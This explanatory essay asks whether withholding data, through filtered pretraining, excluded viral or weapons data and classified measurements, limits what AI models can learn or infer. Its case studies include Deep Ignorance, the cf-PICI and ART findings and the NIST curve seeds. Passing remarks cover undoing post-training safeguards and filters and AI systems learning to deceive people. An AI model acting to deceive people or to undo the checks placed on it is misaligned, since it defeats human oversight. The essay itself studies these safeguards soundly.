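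For someone trying to withhold data, whether similar examples remain matters more than where the missing ones come from. Similarity is easier to judge in weather than in most fields, because meteorologists know that Pacific and Atlantic cyclones work the same way and that winter storms work differently. Someone without that knowledge might have expected winter storms, which also have low pressure, to substitute for the missing cyclones, and cyclones from a distant ocean to be useless.

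None of the October papers removed anything from a model's training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they recommend more removal experiments. The most direct one would be to train a probabilistic model on data with no strong tropical cyclones from any ocean and see whether any of its forecasts include a Category 5 storm.

Sun et al. and Zhang et al. both suggest filling such gaps with extreme events from physics-based simulations, which can produce storms that nobody has observed. An AI model could then learn about Category 5 cyclones without any real ones in its training data. How well this worked would depend on how closely the simulated storms matched real ones, which meteorologists can check using the cyclones they have measured.

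## AI models trained with hazardous data left out

Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data to test how it would perform. AI developers leave out hazardous science for a more practical reason, hoping that the model will be of little use to anyone trying to build a weapon. This approach fails if the model can infer the missing facts from the remaining data.

### Biological models without viral data

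Some AI models are trained on biological sequences instead of text. ESM3 generates proteins, and its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2 predicts and generates DNA, and its developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants, animals and people.

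*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models did worse on viruses because of the data left out of their training, and cites the two cases in proposing limits on access to some pathogen data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) had Evo 2 rank mutations in human viruses by their effect, then compared its rankings with laboratory measurements from 16 datasets. On a scale where 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means that they agree perfectly, Evo 2 averaged 0.034, so its rankings had almost no relation to the measured effects.

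That score alone does not prove that the exclusion was responsible. Models trained without such an exclusion scored higher, but they also differ from Evo 2 in other ways. A cleaner test would compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on all the data, as Sun and colleagues did with their weather model. Later studies partly restored the excluded capabilities, and Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that filtering data is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

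### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison with language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on the same text with biology related to weapons removed. They wanted to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers cannot monitor how people use these models or recall the copies. Users can switch off any program that screens a model's answers, but it is harder for them to extract knowledge the model never learned.

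The researchers used an AI model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of those terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in a shorter final stage. The milder filter was identical in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless, so the filter removed only about 5 percent. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the filtered models did not get less training.

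The team measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to test knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25 percent, but the team found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. They had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50 percent, so on the original test, a model with real knowledge of the subject could score barely higher than one that always picked the longest answer.

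The team therefore dropped the questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options together. On this harder test, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice test, though by less than the best safeguards the team added after training. Those safeguards were much easier to undo.

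Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the team saw no net loss on subjects outside biology, though a biology filter is least likely to damage those subjects. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the filter also discarded many harmless documents. The team also added false biology to the training text, but found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering.

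The models were weak for their size even in 2025, and the tests measured factual knowledge. Answering a question about laboratory work is much easier than doing the work. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, but a high score would not have shown that it could help someone build a weapon.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a similar experiment the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text.

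On multiple-choice questions about these weapons, the unfiltered model scored 33.7 percent and the filtered one 30.8 percent. The company calls this a 33 percent reduction because it counts only points above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and those fell from 8.7 to 5.8. The difference is probably real, since it is several times larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points in each score, but the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

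Scores for general knowledge, prose and computer code did not fall significantly, though the results for mathematics were noisier. Removing more text would have reduced the hazardous score further, but an overly strict filter mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, so the team chose a setting that left that knowledge intact. O'Brien and colleagues had deliberately removed too much rather than too little, which may be one reason their filter had a larger effect. The two teams used different models, subjects and tests, so their results cannot show how much the stricter filter contributed.

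Anthropic also had trouble judging its filters in advance. The team had no labelled examples of harmful and harmless documents, so they had AI models write some. A large model following written instructions did best on these examples, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the team had a smaller model flag suspicious documents and the large one check them. This combination should have been more precise, but it slightly raised the hazardous score. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the AI-written ones.

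### Removing medicine from larger models

Small models have little hazardous knowledge, so it is hard to study the effect of removing it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered medical content out of the training data and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. They trained models of several sizes, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

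Earlier filters had removed whole documents, but Rathi and Radford also tried removing individual tokens. They had reason to think that short passages matter, because GPT-2, an early language model, had picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. When a mostly harmless document contains one hazardous sentence, a document filter must either keep that sentence or lose the rest of the document.

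The largest model with individual tokens removed from its training data did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, but did not get noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. It answered everyday health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. On medical text, it performed like an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with one-thirtieth of the computing power.

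The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which answers the worry that larger models would make up for the missing text and leave filtering with little effect. But the filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly. Filtering delayed their progress, and models with 1.8 billion parameters are far too small to show how long that delay would last in the largest models. The experiment also does not show whether the filtered models improved because the filter had missed some medical text or because they could infer medical knowledge from biology and other subjects.

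### Where filtering works less well

Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They add that developers often do not publish how much data they removed, which makes such results hard to compare. Their review and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both find that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. For instance, removing toxic language from the training data has not reliably made models harder to provoke into using it.

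O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can be picked up almost anywhere in the data. If they are right, filtering may work less well than some hope against misbehaviour by AI systems themselves. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people. That might keep a model from learning particular strategies without making it any less inclined to deceive.

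Filtering training data also has practical and political drawbacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls control of training data powerful, but warns that experiments are expensive, prone to error and slow to give results. A developer may not find out that a filter failed until the whole model has been trained. *Position* (2026), a paper about the misuse of alignment methods, points out that a censor could use the same filters to suppress any unwanted subject. A censor who altered public datasets could also affect models whose developers didn't know about the changes.

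### Information supplied at the time of use

A model can use information it never learned in training if someone includes it with a question. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 summaries of biology papers and had an AI model write, for each summary, a question that an expert should be able to answer unaided but a non-expert should need the summary to answer. When the researchers supplied the summaries, the filtered models answered well.

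Many AI systems can now search the web, which weakens data exclusion when the removed material is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases a person could run the same search, so the model adds little. That holds if finding the right page is the hard part, but a capable model could still help a great deal if understanding the page or combining it with others is harder. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own subject better than non-experts. A model trained without a subject might therefore search it badly, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

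A web search may find a paper that a developer removed from an AI model's training data, but it cannot find a measurement that exists only in a classified archive, or one that nobody has made because of a ban. A filtered model's results with a search tool are therefore a poor guide to how well AI would perform without classified or banned data.

A company that keeps its model on its own computers could train it without the hazardous material and supply that material only to users it trusts, such as registered biologists. It can also control what the model answers. The news outlet WDBO reports that Anthropic's more recent models, including Claude Fable 5, restrict answers to a wide range of biology questions that could serve good or harmful purposes.

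### The unnamed city

Even if a developer filters out every statement of a fact, the remaining documents may contain enough evidence to work it out. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) used a harmless fact to test whether language models could do this.

Researchers further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that already knew ordinary geography, on statements that each gave the distance or direction of "City 50337" from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement gave City 50337's real name or country. When the researchers then asked what City 50337 was, the model identified it as Paris without being shown the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

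A person could solve this with a globe. One distance places the city on a circle around a known city. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. The model had about 5,000 statements for each hidden city, with small errors added to the distances. Across five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56 percent of the time. It could also use what it had worked out to answer a question about food. When asked to choose the hidden city's typical food from a list that included dishes of neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57 percent.

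In another task, models trained on individual coin flips had to work out whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 percent of the time, a distinction that takes at least 122 flips to make with 90 percent confidence. The researchers could identify the coin a model had trained on from its answers in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4, its more capable successor. GPT-3.5 also trained on the inputs and outputs of hidden functions and could often write down simple ones, such as adding 14, but struggled with more complicated ones.

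GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. This suggests that the ability to infer hidden facts grows as models improve, but the two models may also have differed in design and training. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because the test tasks were simple and the training statements all concerned the hidden facts. In ordinary training data, the clues would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents.

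### Later evidence on inference

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are a poor guide to what the strongest models can infer today. Much of the later research is on how models generalise from patterns in their training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that called themselves risky after researchers trained them to choose risky options. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were living in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models learn more from a source when other training text shows it to be reliable.

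These results confirm that models can learn things that no single training document states. But in the first two cases, every training example supported the same conclusion, and nobody had tried to remove that conclusion from the rest of the data. The results therefore don't settle whether a model could assemble a dangerous capability from the harmless text that a real filter lets through, which Casper and colleagues still listed as an open question in 2026.

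Researchers can also easily mistake a model's memory for inference. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a language model with 20 billion parameters had to choose between two explanations of scientific evidence, so guessing would score 50 percent. One explanation was a true reinterpretation, such as Einstein's account of effects that Lorentz had attributed to the ether. The researchers posed each problem with the real names and then with every name disguised.

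| Problem | Real names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Einstein or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented problems | 83% | 25% |
| All five problems | 87% | 48% |

The model did well when it could recognise the problem and no better than guessing when it could not. This suggests that it was recalling the history of science, but recall cannot explain why scores also fell on the invented problems, which had no history to recall. The names must have helped there in some other way. Five problems and one fairly small model are too little evidence for a general rule.

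### Implied facts and lone measurements

Whether a model can recover a removed fact depends partly on the model and partly on what the remaining text implies. If a developer deletes every mention of the distance between Paris and Tokyo from a training set but leaves in the cities' latitudes and longitudes, anyone who knows the Earth's size and some geometry can still calculate the distance. One model may fail to do so, but a better one could succeed, because the remaining text determines the answer.

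Suppose the developer deletes from the training text the number of people who crossed a particular bridge one Tuesday in 1987. A clerk counted them and recorded the result only in a notebook. A model might use counts from other bridges to estimate a figure between 8,000 and 12,000, and a better model might narrow that to between 9,000 and 10,000. But if the remaining text is equally consistent with 9,412 and 9,655, no model can deduce which one the clerk wrote down.

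Many scientific results lie between these cases, because theory narrows the possible answers without fixing one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules (such as which of two numbers is larger), and arbitrary facts, which people have to observe (such as the year a novel came out). The paper places scientific discovery between the two, on a "frontier" of statements that the known evidence makes plausible but does not settle.

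In their theory, if a share *p* of a model's guesses on that frontier is true, the expected ratio of discoveries to false statements is *p*/(1 − *p*). That is one falsehood per discovery when *p* is one-half, and nine when *p* is one-tenth. A list of such guesses could still save a laboratory a great deal of work, since ten candidates are much easier to test than a thousand, but someone would have to test them.

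The researchers tried this in materials science by training models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties. They counted only exact matches with known answers dated after the models' original training data ended. The models found some of these answers, and found more when a larger share of the facts in their new training set appeared only once, which in the theory indicates that many similar facts remain unseen. These models had trained on plenty of other materials, so the result applies to new cases within a well-documented field and does not show how they would have done if the whole field had been missing from their training data.

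In mathematics, axioms and definitions fully determine many answers, so AI can reach them without new measurements. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that, while they were working on their paper, leading models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Filtering measurements out of the training data could not have hidden this counterexample, because it did not depend on any.

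Language models trained only on old text offer a harmless way to study the other extreme. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The models get worse at predicting descriptions of events from around the date their training text ends, and stay worse for later events. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931, treated a second world war as unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. These failures are weak evidence about Talkie's ability to reason, because nothing published by 1930 determined what would happen in 2026.

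A scientific theory might be different. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Talkie's developers on a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Some of the evidence already existed, since astronomers had long known of a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that the theory would explain. But a success would be convincing only if the training text contained nothing written after 1911. Talkie could name the American president from 1933 to 1937, so later information had evidently got past its developers' filter.

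Experiments with filtered language models also give some evidence on whether models can infer what was left out of their training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did no better than chance on the harder test, even though their training text still included a great deal of science. Rathi and Radford's largest model had learned biology but still failed the medical exams. At these sizes, models did not work out a removed subject from related ones. Neither team tested a model that could reason at length before answering, as today's strongest models can. Longer reasoning could help such a model work out facts that its training data implies, such as the distance from Paris to Tokyo, but it would not supply facts that the data doesn't imply, such as the clerk's count.

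## AI that reached unpublished or undisclosed facts

In 2025 and 2026, scientists and AI companies described cases in which an AI system reached an answer that a laboratory had not published or a government had never disclosed. Developers who filter a model's training data know roughly what they removed, but these cases were not controlled experiments, and in each one the system may already have had some of the answer.

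### A match with an unpublished finding

In February 2025 Google announced the AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents built on its Gemini model. A researcher sets a goal, and the agents propose hypotheses, criticise and rewrite them, and rank the results. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, could test it on a question his group had already answered by experiment, because the group had not yet published the answer.

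The question was about pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which live in bacteria and spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that injects the DNA into a bacterium. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that cf-PICIs build their own heads but no tails, so they cannot infect anything on their own. Yet they occur in more than 200 bacterial species, and most phages can infect only a few species.

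Penadés's group asked the co-scientist how cf-PICIs had spread so widely. The co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that they take tails from many different phages. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this matched the mechanism the group had confirmed. Live Science's headline, *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, overstates the comparison, because the scientists spent part of the 10 years doing experiments and the co-scientist did none.

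The main objection is that much of the answer was already in print. In January 2023 the same group had reported that cf-PICIs take phage tails, in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, and the co-scientist had been given that paper. At the time, the group thought a cf-PICI could use only the tails of a phage infecting the same cell. Later experiments showed that cf-PICIs also release tailless heads, which attach to loose tails outside the cell. Penadés himself has said that everything the system needed was already published in separate pieces, and that the system put them together.

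The missing step was therefore short, since someone who knew that cf-PICIs take tails, and was asked how they reach so many species, might well guess that they take tails from many phages. The co-scientist may even have had an advantage because it did not account for the supposed limit that had misled the specialists. The group also chose a question it knew to have a good answer, which a laboratory starting from nothing could not have done.

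Still, the published papers only suggested the answer, and the group needed experiments to establish it. Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues assessed the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses and found that some of those below the first opened new lines of research. A laboratory without their results would have had a useful list but could not have told from it that the first hypothesis was right. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a discovery when they use systems of this kind.

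### A pattern in public DNA

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced that its Claude models, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found a new system in the DNA of phages. The system, called ART, consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a long row of repeated DNA units. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that became the basis of gene editing.

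About 950 AI agents ran the search in 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. The company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), adds that the session transcripts show that Claude noticed the repeats while reading the DNA sequences directly.

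Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarises his New York Times interview, reports his concern that Anthropic had used these findings to train later models.

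Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre later told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same. He said he was not accusing the company of deliberately taking his work and could not prove that it had. According to Recul, Mestre thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

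Anthropic's own documents give this second complaint some support. According to its announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But the technical report describes a first phase without human intervention and a second in which, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

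Claude plausibly found the pattern without Mestre's notes, because the repeats were in the DNA data it searched. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many people in the field knew about these systems. The transcripts can't rule out a leak, because they show what Claude read during the search but not what its training had made it likely to notice. Anthropic could test this by asking the same model to describe these enzymes without access to the database. If it described the repeats correctly, it had probably learned about them in training.

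Nobody knows what ART does. Human scientists at Anthropic showed that phages copy the repeats into short pieces of RNA during an infection, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active. Some biologists therefore objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The data that Claude used to find the cluster does not seem to be enough to reveal its function.

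### The seeds of the elliptic curves

The clearest case came a month later, from cryptography. Many websites and devices prove their identity with digital signatures based on elliptic curves, which are equations of the form

y² = x³ + ax + b

with all the arithmetic done on whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of recommended curves. Their designers had obtained *b* for each curve by putting a number called a seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from a desired output. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds and never explained where they came from.

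The hash prevented the NSA from choosing a convenient *b* directly. But if the agency knew of a secret weakness that affected a small share of curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that people had reason to be suspicious because the NSA put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator. The best available explanation was more innocent, that Jerry Solinas, a mathematician at the agency, had reportedly hashed a joke about himself and a colleague and then forgotten the wording. Amateurs searched for the phrase, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for it.

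In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Claude found the answer in under half an hour. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) summarizes the answer as "It's just timestamps". The employee did not mention the joke phrase, but Claude could have read about it in training because the story had been online for years.

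Somebody generated the seeds for the main NIST elliptic curves by starting an ordinary random number generator with the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked this with his own program. For P-256, the best-known curve, the clock read 871,696,354, which is the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to 01:52:34 GMT on 16 August 1997. Starting the generator with that number and taking its output 20 bytes at a time gives the published seed on the 1,842nd attempt. Other clock readings from 1997 and 1998 give the seeds of the other main curves.

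Coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Those two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 10,000 outputs for each second would produce about 6 × 10¹¹ candidates, out of about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte seeds. If the real seed had come from somewhere else, the chance of finding it among the candidates would be less than one in 10³⁶. Coincidence is even less likely because the same method reproduces several seeds.

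The result also makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. Valsorda imagines an NSA free to choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves from that second. That gives about 63 million × 16, or roughly a billion (2³⁰), choices. Critics of the curves had described a hypothetical attack that needed a choice of about 2⁷⁰ seeds. If finding a weak curve took 2⁷⁰ attempts, 2³⁰ attempts would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding one.

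The recipe produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA supplied, and Valsorda could not find a rule that explains which ones the NSA skipped. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) lists other unexplained details, including one seed for a less used family of curves.

Claude recovered a fact that the NSA had not disclosed, using only published numbers and standard software. This was possible because the published seeds contained enough information to identify their origin. If Solinas had rolled dice and thrown away the record, the seeds would have contained no trace of the method.

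### Answers that a calculation can check

Anyone can check Claude's answer for the elliptic-curve seeds by running the program and comparing the numbers. A hint in Claude's training data would make the feat less impressive, but the answer would be just as certain. By contrast, Penadés's group needed experiments to establish where cf-PICIs get their tails.

Mathematics offers many answers of the first kind. One is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that AI models helped to find in 2026. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A simple one is

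(x, y) → (x + y², y)

The Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks a small area around each point. Here it is 1 everywhere, and another rule of the same type, (u, v) → (u − v², v), undoes the original. The conjecture is that whenever the determinant of a rule of this type is the same non-zero number everywhere, another rule of the same type undoes it.

A single rule disproves the conjecture if it has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place. Such a rule can't be undone, because the result could have come from either point. Finding one was extremely hard, but checking it takes only the algebra of multiplying out the determinant and substituting the two points. The counterexample therefore proves the conjecture false, regardless of who or what proposed the counterexample.

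Missing measurements often don't slow cryptography research either, because the designs it studies are public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used a Claude model to find better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use.

However, calculation alone cannot test assumptions about the physical world. This was not a problem for the elliptic-curve seeds, because the seeds are numbers and the generator is a fixed procedure. For cf-PICIs, more than one explanation fit the published facts, so checking against those facts could not have replaced the experiment.

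### Predicting the results of experiments

Good predictions can help scientists choose which experiments are worth doing, even when only an experiment can settle a question. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test of the ability to predict experimental results. In each question, a human expert or model sees two versions of the summary of a recent Journal of Neuroscience paper, the original and one with altered results, and has to pick the original.

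The researchers measured each model's perplexity on each version. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next, so the version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Models picked the original about 81 percent of the time and experts about 63 percent, while guessing would score 50 percent. Both were right more often when they were more confident, and a model given further training on neuroscience papers did better still.

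That is a large lead over the experts, but choosing between two written results is much easier than predicting one from nothing. In a follow-up study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. The study concludes that language models are general pattern learners. Scientific papers evidently contain patterns that help predict new results, and a model can use them without reading an argument in the order a scientist would.

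Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how, by 2026, two Claude models had designed proteins meant to bind to 15 target molecules. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, and found successful designs for 14 of the targets. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that 26.7 percent of Mythos Preview's designs worked, as did 22.6 percent of Opus 4.8's. It adds that in many cases the results improved on those of earlier design competitions for the same targets.

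About three-quarters of the designs failed, so individual predictions were far from reliable, but a laboratory can test several designs. If each had an independent 26.7 percent chance of working, a batch of ten would have a more than 95 percent chance of including at least one that worked. The real odds vary because some targets are harder than others and designs for the same target tend to fail together. The models greatly reduced the number of proteins worth making, but laboratory tests were still needed to show which ones worked.

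### How leaks and missing failures raise the score

A model may appear to predict a result that it has already read. Suppose a model can predict 60 percent of results it has not seen, but a quarter of the answers in a test appeared in its training data and it remembers all of them. It will score 70 percent, with 25 points from memory and 45 from prediction. The BrainBench team looked for signs that its models had memorised the summaries and found none, but such checks get harder as training sets grow and developers disclose less about them.

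An answer can leak without a published paper, through a conference talk, a thesis or, as Mestre feared, a conversation with the model itself. A question can also reveal part of its answer, as Penadés's may have done. Or a model may have pieced the answer together from scattered hints, which takes real ability but means the answer was less hidden than it seemed.

Scientific journals introduce a different bias, because they are more likely to publish experiments that worked. Suppose laboratories run 1,000 experiments and 300 find the hoped-for effect. Journals publish 270 of those 300, but only 70 of the 700 that found nothing. A program that always predicts success would be right about 79 percent of the time on the published experiments, but 30 percent on all of them. BrainBench is harder to beat with such a simple rule, since both versions of each summary look like a publishable result, but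 it contains no unpublished experiments, which are among those whose results someone relying on public data would most need to predict.

People also report AI successes selectively. If 20 laboratories each give a system one unpublished problem, and it has a 10 percent chance of solving each, the chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If only the successful laboratories publish, readers will see the successes and none of the failures. The co-scientist's success with cf-PICIs was real, but by itself it can't show how often the system would succeed with other groups' unpublished results.

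The remedy is to record predictions before the experiment and publish all of them, including the wrong ones. The fusion researchers at Livermore recorded their 2022 ignition forecast beforehand. The protein design work came closer to doing both, since outside companies ran the tests and the published success rates include the failures.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can also predict well for a reason that won't hold in new conditions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict their future positions very accurately. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

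The researchers gave the trained network a small amount of data for a new task and looked at how it filled in the rest. If the network had learned Newton's law, it should have easily learned the forces on the planets and predicted them correctly in cases it had not been shown. It failed to do so, and when the researchers used software to find a formula that fitted its force predictions, the formula was nonsense.

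*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a later paper that tries to explain the failure, compares the network to Johannes Kepler, who described the shapes of the planets' orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained them. One of Kepler's rules is T² = a³, where T is the length of a planet's year in Earth years and *a* is its average distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance. A planet four times as far out as the Earth has a year of eight Earth years, because 4³ and 8² are both 64.

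Newton's law shows that a planet's year also depends on the mass of its star, M. With M in multiples of the Sun's mass, Kepler's rule becomes T² = a³/M. Around a star twice as heavy as the Sun, the same planet would have a year of √32, or about 5.7 Earth years, but someone who knew only Kepler's version would still say eight. Checking that version against more of the Sun's planets would have increased their confidence in it and done little to reveal the problem, because all the planets orbit the same star. Data on Jupiter's moons would have revealed it. Their T² is also proportional to a³, but it is about 1,000 times a³ because Jupiter is so much lighter than the Sun.

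Vafa and colleagues also found that models that scored higher on their test performed better when retrained for new tasks that depended on the underlying law. The network they tested was small by the standards of 2026, and a modern language model can reproduce Newton's law from its training data. If nobody has written down a system's law, accurate predictions in familiar conditions would not show whether a model had learned that law or only a rule like Kepler's.

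## Data scarcity as a brake on dangerous capabilities

People who hope that missing data will slow a dangerous capability rely on four premises:

1. The capability depends on the data.
2. Public sources do not already imply the data.
3. Producing the data again would be expensive, slow or easy to detect.
4. The person or government that wants the capability cannot go ahead without the data.

Someone who is 80 percent sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be 41 percent sure that all four hold. But a premise can be partly true. If a government needed three years to reproduce the missing data, withholding it would delay that government by up to three years, which may be long enough to matter.

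### Needed, and not already implied

Some dangerous capabilities require no experimental data. AI systems have found weaknesses in cryptographic schemes by calculation alone, so restricting such data would not have stopped them.

Nuclear weapons design needs measurements. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis cites research showing that 10 to 30 percent of US nuclear tests served to check the computer codes, not a particular weapon. Even with these checks, designers were often happy if a result came within 25 percent of their prediction. The government probably would not have used so many tests to check its codes if they had been reliable without them.

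A capability that needs data may not need one particular dataset, so withholding one set of results achieves little if similar results stay public. The weather model trained without strong cyclones from one ocean still learned a good deal about them from data on other oceans.

People may also be able to derive the missing data from public sources, even if nobody has done so yet. Zhang and Henderson report in *AI “Born Secret”?* that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976, and that the government classified his work. Nobody built the design, so it is evidence only about crude weapons on paper, as is the government's own open-literature exercise in the 1960s.

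Some information stays secret only because nobody has combined the published facts that would reveal it. Better AI makes that information less safe, but not information that can't be worked out from public sources.

### The cost of repeating an experiment

Few kinds of data are as hard to reproduce as nuclear test data. A country that wanted its own archive would need nuclear material and a test site, and it would have to accept the risk of being caught, because the monitoring network would probably detect all but very small explosions.

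Biological data are easier to produce, but Bloomfield and colleagues argue that they are still expensive enough that restricting them is worthwhile. Many people now have access to computing power and programming skill, whereas laboratory measurements take money and expertise. In their view, this makes data one of the most effective things to control.

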